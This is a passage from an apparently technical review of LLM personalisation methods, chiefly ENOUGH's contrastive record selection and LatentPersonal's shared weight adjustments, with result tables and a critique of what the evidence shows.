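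DPL, an earlier method from the same group, makes the comparison in words and needs no training. It uses a language model to describe how a customer differs from other reviewers, then adds the description to the prompt. With a 32-billion-weight model, this scored 0.011 to 0.017 higher on METEOR than using a summary of the customer's own history. This is modest evidence that comparing users can help a model without extra training, provided someone sets up the comparison for it.

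### Crediting only what other people's records can't supply

*Less Is Personal* uses contrast to choose which of a user's records go into the prompt. Its method, ENOUGH, starts with an empty profile and adds records one at a time from 20 retrieved candidates. It stops when it predicts that another record wouldn't be worth the extra tokens. Training changes only the controller, a small network that makes these choices, and the language model stays frozen.

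To train the controller, the method compares each record with three similar ones from other users. Let $\ell(S)$ be the average log-probability per token that the language model gives to the user's real output when the prompt contains profile $S$. Let $S_{-r}$ be the profile without record $r$, and $S_{-r} \oplus m_k$ the profile with another user's record $m_k$ in its place. The credit for record $r$ is

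$$\rho_r = \big[\ell(S) - \ell(S_{-r})\big]_+ - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\big[\ell(S_{-r} \oplus m_k) - \ell(S_{-r})\big]_+$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose the user's own record improves the log-probability by 0.03, and the three replacements change it by +0.02, +0.01 and −0.06. The replacements count as 0.02, 0.01 and 0, an average of 0.01, so the user's record gets a credit of 0.02. If the harmful replacement had counted as −0.06, the credit would have doubled to 0.04.

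The method avoids the main flaw of the wrong-user control by ignoring the harm that replacements do. It also gives no credit unless the whole profile beats an empty one. However, the controller learns to maximise this credit together with the profile's improvement over no profile, minus a penalty for tokens, so it can still choose a record that is merely a good worked example.

ENOUGH beat eight other ways of choosing or using records on all six LaMP tasks tested. With Qwen3.5-9B, it tagged 53.9% of films correctly, compared with 52.1% for PURPLE, the strongest competitor overall. Its profiles averaged 510 tokens instead of 905. These scores alone don't show whether ENOUGH had found more personal records or just better examples, so the study changed the records in the finished prompts.

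| Records in the prompt | Gain in log-probability over no profile | Quality index |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.041 | 100.0 |
| Other users', matched on content | 0.024 | 99.1 |
| Inputs and responses shuffled | 0.018 | 98.7 |
| Random other users' | 0.012 | 98.5 |
| Ownership labels reassigned | 0.011 | 98.6 |
| Another user's whole profile | 0.005 | 98.0 |

Three of the rows split the 0.041 gain into parts. Records from random strangers still provided 0.012, presumably because they showed the model what the task looked like. Using strangers' records with content similar to the user's added another 0.012. By this measure, more than half of the gain came from better task examples. The remaining 0.017, about 41%, depended on having the right person's records.

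The 41% may be too high. The controller picked the user's records from 20 candidates for their expected usefulness, whereas the replacements only had to resemble the records they replaced. Some of the gap could therefore come from this difference in selection. To correct for this, the controller would also need to choose from 20 matched records by another user.

In the row for reassigned ownership labels, the gain fell from 0.041 to 0.011. According to the study, this test keeps the records' contents the same and changes only who they supposedly belong to. But the prompt has no field for the owner, so the language model shouldn't have been able to detect the change. The procedure must have altered the prompts in some way that the description leaves out, so this row is weak evidence about ownership.

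The replacements matched the originals fairly closely, differing by an average of 0.04 standard deviations on the characteristics used for matching, compared with 0.18 for random records. The analysis left out the 12.5% of selected records that didn't have three suitable replacements. These may include the most distinctive records, since those are harder to match. Matching was weaker for tweets because LaMP's tweet histories don't include what the user was responding to.

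Human raters also liked the results. Three people compared ENOUGH's headlines and tweets with PURPLE's, on 200 examples per task. They could see the user's history but didn't know which output was which.

| Question | ENOUGH preferred | PURPLE preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the user's style, headlines | 61.3% | 17.7% |
| Closer to the user's style, tweets | 60.3% | 17.7% |

The raters agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.41 to 0.47 across the questions. Both methods used the right person's records, so the comparison shows that ENOUGH chooses better from a user's history, not that its output would suit that user better than it would suit someone similar. The raters also preferred ENOUGH for faithfulness to the task in 53.7% to 56.0% of cases, so some of its advantage probably came from general quality.

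All the main tests used later items from existing users, so they don't show how well the controller would work for new users. It may well work for them, because it stores nothing about individual users and the language model never changes, but what it learned about which records are useful could still reflect the people it was trained on.

### Is the ability already there?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* that models can personalise without further training but need help to do so. They gave a frozen model a description of a user's preferences that a person had inferred from the user's past interactions. The model's answers became substantially more personalised.

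This shows that the model could act on a preference, but a human had inferred it. The LUCid tests showed the same gap between using a stated fact and inferring it.

Chen and colleagues then trained a system, LatentPersonal, to do the inferring. It adds a small set of adjustments to the model's weights, which all users share, and works out from a user's interactions how strongly to apply each one:

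$$\Delta W_u = \sum_{i=1}^{16} z_{u,i}\, b_i a_i^{\top}$$

The products $b_i a_i^{\top}$ are the 16 shared adjustments, and only the numbers $z_{u,i}$ differ between users. No test user appeared in the training data, and adapting to a new user required no further training. The table compares LatentPersonal with putting the same interactions in the prompt of the untrained model, Llama 3.1 8B. A model judge rated from 1 to 10 how well the content of each answer suited the user.

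| Benchmark | One interaction, untrained | One interaction, trained | Eight interactions, untrained | Eight interactions, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCUPID | 3.85 | 5.95 | 5.52 | 6.24 |
| PRISM | 4.11 | 4.28 | 5.84 | 5.79 |
| PersonaMem | 4.87 | 6.14 | 6.39 | 6.42 |
| PIR | 4.19 | 4.38 | 6.51 | 6.58 |

With one interaction, training helped a lot on two of the benchmarks. With eight, the untrained model was about as good as the trained one on every benchmark except HiCUPID, where it caught up with 16 (6.55 against 6.44). This is better evidence for a latent ability than the human-written description, because the untrained model had to work from the interactions themselves. It also suggests that training mainly reduces the number of examples the model needs.

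However, the judge's scores are weak evidence for this. On PIR, LatentPersonal's score rose from 4.38 with one interaction to 6.58 with eight, while its word overlap with the answers users wanted fell slightly, from 0.393 to 0.385. The judge also read the user's history, so a longer history may itself have raised the scores. Comparing methods given the same number of interactions is safer, though still subject to the usual problems with model judges.

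With 16 interactions on HiCUPID, the judge rated the trained system and the untrained model about equally, but the trained system scored about twice as high on word overlap, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.432 against 0.211. Training evidently brought the answers much closer to the benchmark's wording, which could have happened without making the system any better at adapting to individual users.

The best evidence that LatentPersonal distinguishes users comes from changing its 16 numbers. On HiCUPID, a user's own numbers worked better than both another user's numbers and the average across users. The comparison with the average is more informative because it excludes the harm a wrong profile can do. Blending two users' numbers gradually shifted the model's performance from favouring one user to favouring the other. But Chen and colleagues trained a separate system for each benchmark, so each system's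 new users came from the same dataset as the users it had learned from.
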